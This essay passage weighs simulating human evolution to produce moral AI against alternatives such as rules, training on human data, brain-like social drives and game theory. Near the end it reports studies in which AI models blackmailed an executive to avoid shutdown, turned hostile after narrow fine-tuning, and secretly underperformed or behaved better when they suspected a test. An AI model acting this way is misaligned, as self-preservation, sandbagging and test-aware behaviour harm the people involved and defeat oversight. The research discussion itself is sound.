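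People supplied the morality in the hunter-gatherer simulation through both the four moral types and the agents' instructions. The instructions, described by Zhou and colleagues, include a form that every agent fills in as its memory. For each hunt, agents record whether the killer divided the meat fairly, whether the killer was a free rider and what retaliation they plan. The form also includes instructions to start planning retaliation after waiting three steps for a share, and a reminder to check that they are being faithful to their moral type. Agents that judge a division unfair and punish the offender are following the form's prompts, so this behaviour can't count as the evolution of a moral capacity.

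Zhou and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that individual agents follow their instructions, but that no prompt specifies which type comes to dominate the population, so that result is emergent. They present the method as a complement to mathematical models and a source of hypotheses. This is a good partial reply, because a biologist can study which of several existing traits spreads without explaining where the traits came from.

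But human writing can also affect what happens to the population. The selfish agents lost partly because they attacked each other, and the instructions left that choice to the language model. These runs can't show whether any intelligent egoist would see its own kind as the main threat, or whether the model produced that reasoning because egoists in human stories tend to turn on each other.

Another possible defence comes from theories of human moral evolution. Boehm and Kitcher both start with creatures that can already talk, plan and care about some of their companions, and ask how such creatures came to live by rules. Language-model agents are the first simulated agents that can do any of this, and the coalition that killed two selfish agents looks a lot like Boehm's bands. But Boehm's first rule-makers had no earlier moral codes to draw on. A language model has learned from thousands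 of them, so if its agents come up with a rule against hoarding meat, they may only be repeating one from its training data.

Several controls would show how much the inherited text matters:

- Vary the underlying model in every setting. Zhou and colleagues repeated the baseline with two other models, and the kin-focused type did best with all three (in six, seven and five runs out of eight). They did not repeat the three variants. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, since developers train them on much of the same writing.
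- Remove the moral vocabulary. The prompts could describe each type by what it does, without words like "selfish" or "fair", and the memory form could record events without asking for verdicts. The researchers could also replace the prehistoric band with something that has no obvious moral, such as programs exchanging storage space. Zhou and colleagues did try two rewordings of the prompts, but these kept the same meaning, and the test measured whether agents acted according to type, not which type survived.
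- Run the same world with simple coded agents. If four fixed rules produced the same winners, the language model's reasoning would not be needed to explain them.
- Start with agents that have no language, such as small networks like those of the sharing robots, and let any signals evolve too.

Only the last of these would remove the inherited morality completely. But it would also bring back the original difficulty, because no simulation that started without language has produced anything like moral judgement. One compromise would be to train a language model on text without moral content. This would be hard to do thoroughly, because ordinary stories, news reports and even recipes for guests contain assumptions about how people should treat each other.

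### Evidence for and against sensitivity

These simulations give little support to the sensitivity argument where cooperative behaviour is concerned. In every setting of the hunter-gatherer society, at least one of the three types that help others survived to the end of at least three quarters of the runs. In the donation game, however, average cooperation grew over the generations with only one of the three models. A designer who wants cooperation can still choose the model and settings that produce it.

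The results support the dependence premise better on the question of whom a morality protects. Two modest changes, halving the food and removing one round of talk, were each enough to eliminate the agents who cared only for their families. The evidence about early humans leaves such conditions open. Excavations are unlikely to show how long a band 300,000 years ago could discuss a hunt before the animals moved on, or how easily its members could tell an honest stranger from a cheat. However, the researchers supplied the four moralities, so the runs show that conditions can change which of the four survives, but not what range of moralities would have evolved if the agents had been free to develop others.

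The simulations provide almost no evidence about moral capacity. Any ability these agents have to judge actions by norms came from the language model before the simulations began, and none of the settings tested whether that ability could arise or disappear.

The choice of language model can change a simulation's result, as it did in the donation game and may have done across the two versions of the hunter-gatherer study. A designer who uses a language model in place of ancestral minds therefore also has to choose the right model, and nobody knows which model, if any, reasons about a shared carcass as early humans did.

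## The cost of searching unknown conditions and the problem of recognising success

A designer who doesn't know which conditions produced human morality could simulate many possible pasts and keep the ones that turn out well. The designer would then not need to find out how often neighbouring bands fought 300,000 years ago or how easily people changed partners. This is the natural answer to the sensitivity argument's ignorance premise, but it works only if the designer has the resources to run the search and can tell which runs succeeded.

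### How many pasts there are to try

Suppose ten conditions are unknown and the designer tries a low, a middle and a high value of each, giving 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Chance also affects how a run ends, so the designer runs each combination 20 times, for a total of 1,180,980 runs. Even then, if a combination leads to human-like morality in one run out of twenty on average, there is about a 36% chance that none of its 20 runs will produce it.

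Knowledge of the past reduces this number by a factor of three for each condition that researchers can settle exactly, but most of the evidence is weaker. Of the seven conditions graded earlier, five are partly constrained for at least some of the period. If such evidence ruled out one of the three values for five of the ten conditions, 7,776 combinations would remain, requiring 155,520 runs.

The search also needs fewer runs if some conditions make no difference to the outcome. If only six of the ten matter, 729 combinations and 14,580 runs are enough, but the designer has to find out which six. Changing one condition at a time from a middle setting takes only 420 runs, but it misses conditions that matter only in combination. In Spronck and Berendsen's world, for example, making children helpless made sharing common only when the experimenters also removed stealing and started with far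 more agents.

The ten-condition search may also be too simple, because conditions changed over time and several accounts of moral evolution depend on the order of events. If each condition can have one value in an early period and another in a later one, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

A designer who needs only one success doesn't have to try every possible set of conditions. If 1% of runs with randomly chosen conditions lead to human-like morality, 299 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success. If one in a million does, the same chance takes about three million runs. The number of runs needed therefore depends less on how many possible pasts fit the evidence than on what share of them lead to human-like morality, which nobody knows.

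The price of each run varies even more. Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherer society cost an estimated $38 per run. At that price, 1,180,980 runs would cost about $45 million, which a large AI company could afford. But those runs were small, and their moral ideas came from a language model. It would take far more computing to evolve creatures with moral ideas of their own.

### The computing needed to repeat evolution

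Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They assumed that a program has to simulate a creature's brain to find out how well the creature does, so they counted neurons. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects (a one followed by 19 zeros). If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom multiplied by ten to allow for other animals. They then supposed that the program would simulate a billion years of evolution, longer than nervous systems have existed, in one year.

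The remaining computation depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. A simple model takes about 1,000 floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers) to simulate one neuron for one second. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and a more detailed one takes up to 10,000 times that number. Models that treat groups of neurons as units could need a thousandth as many operations as the simple model.

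Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the job would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second for a year. The upper figure follows from their assumptions. The lower one seems a thousand times too low, since the least demanding model still needs about one operation a second per neuron, which gives 10³⁴. But even 10³¹, the figure most favourable to the designer, was far beyond the fastest supercomputer of the time, which performed 10¹⁶ operations a second.

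In November 2026 the fastest supercomputer was LineShine in Shenzhen, at about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The 500 fastest supercomputers together reached about 2 × 10¹⁹, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. Even if all 500 worked on the problem, they would need to be about 500 billion times faster to reach 10³¹ operations a second.

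AI data centres now have much more capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the equivalent of roughly 16 million Nvidia H100 chips was in operation at the end of 2025. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so the total is about 3 × 10²², still about 300 million times too little. This comparison overstates what the chips can do, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its equivalents on theoretical peak performance, and eight-bit numbers are much less precise than the 64-bit numbers used to rank supercomputers.

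The stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach 10³¹ operations per second in about 18 years and 10³⁴ in about 24. Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last without dramatic changes in the economy.

Engineers could also avoid much of the waste in evolution. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as defences against parasites, and mutations that are always lethal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation needed by five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from 10³¹, a reduction of ten orders of magnitude would let about 3% of the world's AI chips complete one run in a year, though a million runs would still be out of reach. With a reduction of 25, a laptop could complete a run. The estimate also assumes that one repetition of Earth's history would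 usually be enough, which is uncertain because of the observation selection effect.

Some of the savings depend on knowing what to select for. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could give evolving creatures a series of gradually harder intelligence tests in an artificial environment that rewards reasoning. To save computing in the same way, a designer of moral agents would need a series of morality tests and some idea of which environments reward morality.

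Another way to reduce the computation is to leave out the insects and start with early humans. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at under 10 million, with under 10¹¹ neurons each. Using the simple neuron model, one run simulating 10,000 such people through 400,000 years in one year would take up to 4 × 10²³ operations a second. That is about 12 times the capacity of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. The designer would also need to start with a working model of an early human brain, which nobody has.

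### Keeping the runs that match known facts

A designer who uses calibration might not have to judge the morality of every run. Calibration means keeping only the runs that reproduce known facts about human societies. For example, a run might have to end with bands of a few dozen adults, many of them unrelated, who approve of bravery and of returning favours. The designer would discard runs in which everyone steals or nobody forms a group.

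If there were eight such facts, each independent of the others and reproduced by half of the combinations, about 231 of the 59,049 combinations would reproduce all eight. In practice, more would probably remain because the facts are correlated. For example, a past that leads people to share food will often also lead them to return favours.

Different histories can fit the same calibration facts because different causes can produce the same behaviour. For example, if the facts concerned only healthy members of one group, both partner-choice agents and parochial altruists might fit them, although they would treat injured hunters and strangers differently.

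It doesn't matter if several histories fit the calibration facts, as long as they all lead to the same morality. The designer wants a moral agent, and an inaccurate prehistory that produced one would do. But the resulting agents may judge differently in situations the facts don't cover, and a home-care robot would meet many of those. The designer can partly check for this by holding some facts back. If runs chosen for their food sharing also reproduce human attitudes to promises, they deserve more trust. Even so, two histories could match every recorded fact and still produce agents that differ on whether to keep a patient's secret.

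Calibration also works better for behaviour than for thought. Robots like Waibel's could share food as often as humans do without judging anything to be unfair.

### How a designer could recognise success

Cooperative behaviour is easy to recognise, because a program can count how often agents share. Moral capacity is harder to detect, because the designer has to know why they share. The designer could test for it by putting the agents in an unfamiliar situation where they gain nothing by being fair, and seeing whether they object when one stranger cheats another. To test moral content, the designer would first have to decide which humans to compare the agents with, and then compare their verdicts over a wide range of cases.

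A designer needs a reliable test of this kind to know which of a million simulation runs succeeded. But a designer who has such a test can use it to select or train agents directly, and so seems to have no need to simulate the human past.

A fairly good test may not be enough either. Suppose one run in 1,000 produces human-like morality, and the test passes 99% of those runs and only 2% of the others. Out of 1,180,980 runs, about 1,170 genuine successes and 23,600 failures would pass, so fewer than one in 20 passing runs would be genuine. A second, equally accurate test would raise the share to about 70% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. Two tests that both rely on what agents say about fairness would probably make many of the same mistakes.

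But a designer with a good test for a result cannot always select for it directly. The Avida researchers had a perfect test for the logic function EQU, yet it evolved only when simpler functions were also rewarded. Selecting only for complete human morality could fail in the same way, because every agent would score zero at the start. A simulated past could still help such a designer, because it might supply useful intermediate stages, though these would not need to be the historical ones.

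Selecting agents by a test also creates a new risk, because the agents evolve to pass it, much as the green-beard organisms in Avida evolved to give just enough to qualify for help. If agents reproduced according to their verdicts on 200 sample disputes, selection would favour whatever got those 200 right, including memorised answers. Applying the test once, after the runs have ended, is safer because none of the agents' ancestors would have gained anything by passing it. But a designer who picks the highest score out of a million runs will still tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck.

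Agents might also be good at passing tests because of how they evolved. If Boehm is right that self-control let selfish people escape punishment, a faithful simulation of human history could produce agents that behave well whenever they think someone is watching, including during a test. Unlike a band of foragers, though, the designer can record what agents do when they believe they are alone.

### Judging a result without defining it

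People can often recognise a good result that they could not have described in advance. An editor can pick out a good story without a formula for one, and most people can see that a division of meat is unfair without a theory of fairness. A designer could therefore let the simulated worlds run and ask people to judge the outcomes. This is a good answer to the worry that someone must define "moral" for the scoring program. Using human judges also makes the test harder to game, because they can think of new questions.

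However, judges would see a morality applied in only a few of the countless situations it covers, whereas a mathematician can check every line of a proof. The judges would also have to interpret creatures with unfamiliar bodies and needs. Among Darwin's imagined hive-dwellers, an outsider might see the killing of a brother as murder when the killer regards it as a duty. If human verdicts are reliable enough to pick out the right run, developers could use them to train a machine-learning system without simulating any prehistory.

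Judges could also examine the agents' internal workings. Gudmunsen expects that designers could isolate an organism's program, trace how its parts evolved and run psychological experiments on it at speed. If they found the part that responds to moral reasons, they could extract it as a "moral module" and give it descriptions of real situations, translated into the terms of the simulated world. He acknowledges that a more complex world is more likely to produce such an organism but makes the organism harder to take apart. The translation could also introduce bias, because someone has to decide which real events correspond to, say, theft in the simulated world.

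This inspection would be easier than examining a human brain, because the designer would have complete records and simpler physics. But a mechanism that makes an agent share is not necessarily moral. The designer would have to decide what distinguishes a moral reason for sharing from a fear of losing partners, so the problem of recognising success would recur when examining mechanisms.

### Whether designers may choose among worlds

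Gudmunsen has a separate reason to keep designers from steering the process. He thinks a moral agent must be responsible for its actions, and that it isn't responsible if another agent is the causal source of those actions, roughly the cause that most reliably brings them about. Parents who conceive a child do not determine which genes it gets, so they are not the causal source of what it does later. Someone who assembled an embryo gene by gene to make a thief would be the causal source of the thefts. Evolution and chance are not agents, so on this view their role in producing an agent does not stop it from being responsible for its actions.

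He concludes that designers should not set goals for their artificial organisms or choose among simulated worlds. If a program generated 10,000 environments and 10,000 starting organisms, he thinks designers should pick at random which ones to run, because choosing those most likely to develop brains may already undermine the organisms' autonomy.

The search breaks this rule because calibration selects worlds for resembling ours, and scoring agents on a moral test gives evolution a goal. A designer who followed the rule strictly would have to run a randomly chosen world and accept whatever evolved, and would lose the advantage of searching.

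The rule less clearly forbids keeping a finished run because its agents turned out well. The agents had their characters before anyone examined them, and an employer who hires an honest person does not make that person honest. But for Gudmunsen, a causal source is a cause that would have produced the same result even in different circumstances. A designer who searches until fair agents appear would have found them in another run if this one had failed. That makes the designer the causal source of the fact that the chosen agents are fair, though perhaps not of any particular agent's fairness.

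Gudmunsen relaxes the rule when he discusses how to make human-like concepts more likely to evolve. He would let designers ensure that the environmental changes thought to have shaped humans occur regularly, because he doubts that this would make the designers the source of many of the agents' actions. His rule therefore seems to be a matter of degree. Arranging a variable climate is acceptable, but rejecting every world whose inhabitants don't share meat as humans do would be much more intrusive.

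Other philosophers reject the principle behind the rule. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson, both quoted by Gudmunsen, see no relevant difference between being shaped by natural forces and by someone's design. Gudmunsen discusses a woman whose character changes completely when she passes through an electrical field. He holds that she remains autonomous if this happens by accident but not if someone arranged it. Her mind afterwards is the same in both cases, so critics can reasonably ask why she should be responsible in only one.

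Anyone who only wants a machine to treat people well can ignore the rule, because such a machine doesn't have to deserve praise for its conduct. The rule is harder for Gudmunsen to ignore, because he hopes for agents with independent values, and a search for human-like morality would discard them.

### Harm to the creatures in the search

A large search makes Bostrom's worry about wronging simulated minds more serious. If each run held 1,000 human-like creatures at a time for 400,000 simulated years, with a new generation every 25 years, it would contain 16 million lives. The full search would contain about 19 trillion, well over 100 times the number of humans who have ever lived.

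Those lives would matter morally only if the creatures had some moral status. In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) set out three ways to decide whether they do. Moral status depends on a capacity for pleasure or suffering in utilitarian approaches, on value in the being itself in deontological approaches, and on having a life that can go well or badly in approaches based on flourishing. They argue that neither an unfamiliar physical make-up nor a human creator would rule out moral status. Creators might even owe their creatures more than strangers would, much as parents have special duties to their children.

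A being that could suffer would matter ethically whether or not biologists classed it as living. *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life*, by Thiel, Bergmann and Grey, cites the theoretical biologist Claus Emmeche, who argues that life requires a material basis and that a simulation consists only of formal processes. Even if this showed that nothing in a computer could be alive, it would not settle whether a simulated creature matters ethically. The harder question is whether such a creature could suffer, and there is no accepted test for this.

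Thiel and colleagues ask whether people should create beings that can suffer in worlds where some suffering is predictable. They find that creation stories, from the Book of Job to *Frankenstein*, share the idea that whoever makes such a world has a duty to avoid or at least reduce its suffering. The traditional defence of creating such a world is that any world rich enough for individual freedom must include the possibility of harm.

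That defence has some force here, because several accounts trace human morality to hunger, war or the punishment of bullies. A designer who removed these conditions might remove the pressures that produced morality. But the defence would justify only suffering that is necessary for the experiment. It would not justify repeating a famine 20 times in each of thousands of worlds to improve the statistics, unless the result was valuable enough to outweigh the harm.

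The ethical problem would probably grow as the search became more successful. Few people would worry about an Avida organism made of 100 instructions, but a creature that can resent unfair treatment is a much better candidate for moral concern. Gudmunsen argues that moral agents need not be conscious, so a run could in principle produce morality without suffering. A designer could not count on this without a way to tell conscious agents from unconscious ones. Stopping a run at the first sign of resentment or distress would limit the harm, but these may also be the first signs of the moral capacity the designer is looking for.

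## Designing moral agents without repeating human evolution

Designers who think that searching for a suitable past through simulation would take too many resources, or be too cruel, can work instead from the results of human evolution. These include people's moral judgements, their writing about them and the brains that produce them. Researchers can study all three without knowing, for example, how early humans shared meat. The main alternatives to simulating the past copy different parts of this inheritance, so they require different amounts of knowledge about its origins.

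### Writing the rules down

A programmer who takes the top-down approach has to define moral principles precisely enough for a machine to apply and add a way to settle conflicts between them. This requires no knowledge of how morality evolved, because the machine receives only people's conclusions about morality. For example, a rule against revealing a patient's secrets works the same way whether respect for promises began with hunting partners or with coalitions against bullies.

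The weakness of building a machine's morality on general principles is that they can be too general to decide particular cases. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, note that engineers often try to rely on values they take to be universal, such as human rights. But no agreed account of human rights settles whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian, or how a system that allocates scarce treatment should weigh patients with different diseases. The engineer has to add further values, and people disagree about those.

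The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson had a program derive a moral rule from cases. In one early system, ethicists judged what a health worker should do when a patient refuses treatment. The program rated each option by how far it satisfied or violated three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. It then searched for a rule that fitted all the judgements. The rule it found was to challenge a refusal if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause either some harm or a severe loss of benefit.

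People can read and criticise a rule like this, which is an advantage over a neural network. But somebody has to translate each new situation into the three duties, and much of the moral difficulty lies in that translation. In an interview, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues describe the aim as building ethical machines that don't depend on the "imperfect" patterns of human behaviour. The early system met this aim only in part, because it still relied on human judgement, using the considered judgements of ethicists instead of ordinary conduct.

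### Learning from what people write and choose

Developers of large language models rely mainly on learning. The details vary, but the usual procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. It picks up moral vocabulary, arguments and examples along with everything else.
2. Trainers show it good answers to many requests and adjust it to imitate them.
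3. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training.
4. Some developers add written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers in the light of these principles, and the revised answers become training material.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution, a document of principles for its Claude models. In it, the company mostly gives reasons instead of rules, keeps absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and asks the model to treat ethical questions as open to inquiry. The developer doesn't have to explain where the human sense of fairness came from, because a model trained on thousands of complaints about unfair shares can usually recognise another one.

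Gudmunsen discusses the imaginary Moral Decision Machine, which applies a database of human moral decisions to new situations. He argues that it could respond to moral reasons just as humans do, but objects that it always defers, like a person with no moral views who phones a wise friend before every decision. On his account, such deference undermines autonomy, and an agent without autonomy isn't responsible for what it does, so the machine is not a moral agent.

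A hospital that only wants its robots to keep secrets can ignore both this objection and his rule against choosing among worlds. It is also unclear how well the objection fits language models. Training changes how they produce answers, rather than giving them a list of earlier decisions to look up. This is somewhat like the way upbringing changes a child, and people also learn most of their morality from others.

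A model may not act on the values it has learned. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave 16 language models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several models from other developers did so in most runs. Models sometimes acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then did it anyway. Explicit instructions against such conduct reduced it but did not eliminate it.

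The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding the shutdown, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. The models may also have suspected a test. In a version where Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that it was, and in under 7% of those where it concluded that it was being evaluated. Still, the experiment shows that a model can state the relevant norm correctly and break it. Moral capacity, as defined earlier, includes being moved by one's judgements, and knowing moral content didn't guarantee that here.

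Further training can also change a model's values unintentionally. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't disclose them. Although the examples contained nothing about ethics, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, sometimes claiming that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed flawed code for a security class. The model had apparently learned something broad about what sort of assistant it was.

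In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles against deception before it acted. Across varied tests, the rate of covert action, such as secretly doing a task badly, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert action. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model behaved better when it recognised a test. Boehm's account of conscience raises the same possibility for simulated humans.

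Newer models have replaced all of these models, so the rates don't describe current systems. A developer who trains a system on human data copies a morality that already exists, so the sensitivity argument's premise that we don't understand morality's origins becomes irrelevant. The developer still has to find out whether the copied morality controls what the system does in situations that weren't tried during training.

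### Building in human-like social drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wants to copy the motives behind moral judgements. His approach relies on dividing the brain into two subsystems, a division that Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains. The learning subsystem begins with little knowledge and learns during an animal's life, much as a neural network does in training. The steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired, supplies the goals and reward signals that shape this learning. Byrnes locates it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its signals make pain unpleasant and make food pleasant when an animal is hungry, and he thinks even compassion ultimately depends on such signals.

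A designer following this approach would identify the innate signals that underlie human social feelings, then write a reward function (the rule that determines when a learning system receives reward) that serves the same purpose. The system would then learn from experience among other people or agents. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* calls the result a "social-instinct AGI", where AGI means a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The alternative is a "controlled AGI", where designers decide what the machine should try to do and choose its rewards accordingly.

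The article argues that raising such a machine in a loving family would not be enough, because upbringing works on a child who already finds other people's approval rewarding and their distress unpleasant. A family would not expect a crocodile raised with the same devotion to develop a conscience.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that if humans can act in ways that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. If humans can't, people are in trouble whatever kind of machine they build. This is a sensible reason to study the approach, but it supports only the claim that such machines could act well, not that they would. People with ordinary social drives have also run slave plantations, and machines with the same drives could do more harm because they could be copied many times.

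Nobody yet knows how to write the reward function. In *Challenges for safe and beneficial brain-like AGI*, Byrnes asks which reward function, combined with life experience, would produce a desire for revenge or a sense of fairness, and says he has no good answer. He expects the answers to be complicated because of what he calls a symbol grounding problem. Suppose a designer wants to reward a machine whenever it sees a friend receive a fair share. The machine forms its concepts of "friend" and "share" while learning, and stores them as unlabeled patterns of numbers. The reward function is written beforehand, so it can't specify which pattern will come to mean "friend". Human genes somehow overcome the same problem, presumably by using simpler cues such as faces, voices and touch.

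This route requires knowing how human moral drives work now, rather than how they evolved. Neuroscientists can examine living brains but not a human band from 300,000 years ago, so the missing knowledge is at least available in principle. History could still matter when choosing what to copy. If Boehm is right that conscience evolved to restrain a desire to dominate, a designer who left out that desire might find that the remaining drives work differently. If Prinz is right that people build morality from general emotions and upbringing, there may be no special moral drive to find, and the designer would have to reproduce much more of human development.

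### Evolving networks to match human verdicts

Don Howard and Ioan Muntean use evolution to fit data, without trying to repeat how humans evolved. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016) proposes an agent that learns from data on human conduct to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. The paper recommends neuroevolution, the simulated evolution of neural networks. In outline, each network is scored on how well its classifications match the human data. Some versions of the method can also add units and connections, so the networks grow more complex over generations.

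Howard and Muntean, in *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), argue that moral agents should learn patterns from data instead of following rules. They connect this with moral particularism, the view that a consideration that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. For example, amusing people is usually a reason to do something, but not if it means humiliating someone in public. They briefly apply their model to a case based on the ecologist Garrett Hardin's lifeboat metaphor, in which the boat has room for only some of the people in the water.

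The procedure needs no theory of moral origins because it uses human data instead of ancestral conditions. But the data leave many situations undecided. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every situation, such as whether anyone consented or whether a child is present, which gives 1,024 possible situations. If people have judged 200 of them, a network can match every judgement and still give any verdict on the other 824. With three possible verdicts for each, the number of ways to fill in the rest has 394 digits. Which one a network produces depends on its structure and evolutionary history, so the result is still contingent, though on a smaller scale than in human evolution. Testing the network on judgements it hasn't seen would reveal some failures, but real situations have far more than ten features, so tests could cover only a small fraction of them.

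The choice of data is also a problem. The 2016 article describes its moral data as recording typical human behaviour, but people often do things they think are wrong. An agent that learned from what people do about distant famines would reach a different verdict from one that learned from what people say about them.

### Designing cooperation without a moral mind

A designer who wants only cooperative behaviour can also do without human data. In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) review years of their work with evolutionary game theory, the kind of modelling used in the stag hunt. They give simple agents an ability, such as recognising a partner's intentions or apologising for a mistake, let strategies compete over many generations, and compare the result with populations that lack the ability. Their main aim is to understand human morality, but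 a designer can use the same models to choose rules for machines that interact with one another.

Pereira and colleagues found that agreements made in advance often promote cooperation better than punishing cheats afterwards, even though agreements are costly to make. Suppose cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3, and proposing an agreement costs 0.5. A partner who accepts and keeps the agreement earns 2, while one who accepts and then cheats earns 3 minus the compensation it owes. Cheating therefore earns less than cooperating once the compensation exceeds 1. They also found that compensation has to be fairly high, but that raising it beyond roughly the cost of making the agreement plus the benefit of cooperation, here 3.5, achieves nothing more.

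In these models, agents sometimes defect by accident and can apologise by paying the injured partner. Forgiveness restores cooperation if the payment is large enough. If it is too small, the population cooperates less than it would with revenge alone, because insincere agents make agreements, break them, pay the small sum and take over. A designer of trading programs could apply this by requiring a program that misses a delivery to pay a meaningful sum before others deal with it again.

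As with food sharing, the designer doesn't need to know what early humans did. But the agents in these models have no notion of being sorry, and the modeller defines sincerity as the size of a payment. The method also concerns agents that can help or harm one another, and a patient with advanced dementia can't reward or punish a care robot. A morality based on mutual advantage therefore gives the robot little reason to treat that patient well. Machines might also cooperate against everyone else. For example, the binding agreements that make deliveries reliable would also help a group of pricing programs keep their prices high.

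| Route | What it copies | What it needs to know about moral origins | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human evolution | The process that produced morality | Which historical conditions mattered, and in what order | The wrong morality, or none |
| Explicit rules | People's moral conclusions | Nothing | Rules conflict, or leave hard cases open |
| Learning from text, judgements and principles | Moral content and the reasoning people attach to it | Nothing | The system knows the norms but doesn't reliably follow them |
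| Human-like social drives | Present-day motives | How those motives work in living brains; history may help in choosing among them | Drives that nobody can yet specify, including harmful ones |
| Networks evolved on human verdicts | A sample of classifications | Nothing | Agreement on known cases and arbitrary verdicts elsewhere |
| Evolutionary game theory | Strategies that sustain cooperation | Nothing | No concern for those who can't reciprocate |

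### Whether training brings evolution's uncertainty back

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that machine learning has the same serious defect as evolution, because both produce minds with goals that nobody chose. Soares summarized the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Humans evolved to enjoy sweet and fatty food because, in the ancestral environment, that enjoyment led them to eat well. Once people had the technology, they invented fast food, and a small gap between what they wanted and what had helped their ancestors became large. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar when an AI that is helpful today gains abilities and options it didn't have in training.

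The argument depends on how training works. In the standard method, gradient descent, a program calculates how a small change to each of the model's numbers would affect its score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve the score, and repeats this a vast number of times. No engineer decides what the numbers should mean. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, in the book's online supplement, describes the outcome as "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer".

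If this is right, a designer who copies human morality through training still faces the sensitivity argument, because the result depends on accidents of the training run instead of accidents of prehistory. The argument claims both that training produces goals that differ from the intended ones and that nobody can predict how they will differ. But the fast food example supports the first claim much better than the second. If every training run produced the same mismatch, developers could discover it in one model and correct for it in the next.

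There is some direct evidence that training can have unpredictable results. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of a small language model to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in random details of training. They all scored about 84% on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on an unusual kind that required recognizing, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Random details of training can therefore greatly affect how a model handles unfamiliar cases. These models were tiny by present standards and the task wasn't moral, so the result doesn't show how much such details affect the values of a large model.

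Two years before the book, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) criticised the comparison with evolution. Quintin Pope was responding to a narrower claim, that AI abilities will leap ahead suddenly as human civilisation did. He pointed out that evolution mostly adjusts how animals learn, and that nearly all of the great deal each animal learns is lost when it dies. In his account, human abilities took off once people could pass substantial knowledge to their successors. AI training has no such bottleneck, because it adjusts the learner directly and keeps the results. Pope adds that developers get the most from their computing power by training one large model rather than spreading it over millions of separate runs, as evolution does.

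The same idea changes what the food example shows, because Pope compares AI training to one person's lifetime, not to the history of the species. People like ice cream because they ate some and their brains rewarded them for it. On this view the learning worked properly, since people came to want what they had been rewarded for. A developer who didn't want a model to acquire such a taste could avoid rewarding it.

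Comparing AI training to learning within a human lifetime, rather than to the evolution of the species, removes one source of unpredictability. Developers can inspect a model's answers and train it again, whereas natural selection could not intervene when a person formed a bad desire. But this does not guarantee good values, because developers can reward only what they notice, and even siblings raised in the same house by the same parents may grow up with very different values.

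*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope goes too far. Even if people can fully explain one development in human history, they can still cite evolution as evidence about other things, and Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. This objection is fair up to a point, but a past case is much weaker evidence once someone identifies the mechanism behind it and shows that the new case lacks it. A comment in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* takes a middle position, that evolution is a good example of how a system trained with a certain reward need not adopt that reward as its goal, or even know what the reward is. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often it will.

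*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training a model for a particular task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. A dog breeder who wants friendly dogs observes the animals and chooses the friendly ones. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related suggestion in 2022. He suggested that if the smartest friendly humans carefully ran a programme to breed for both ability and friendliness, it might keep working until it produced abilities far beyond today's.

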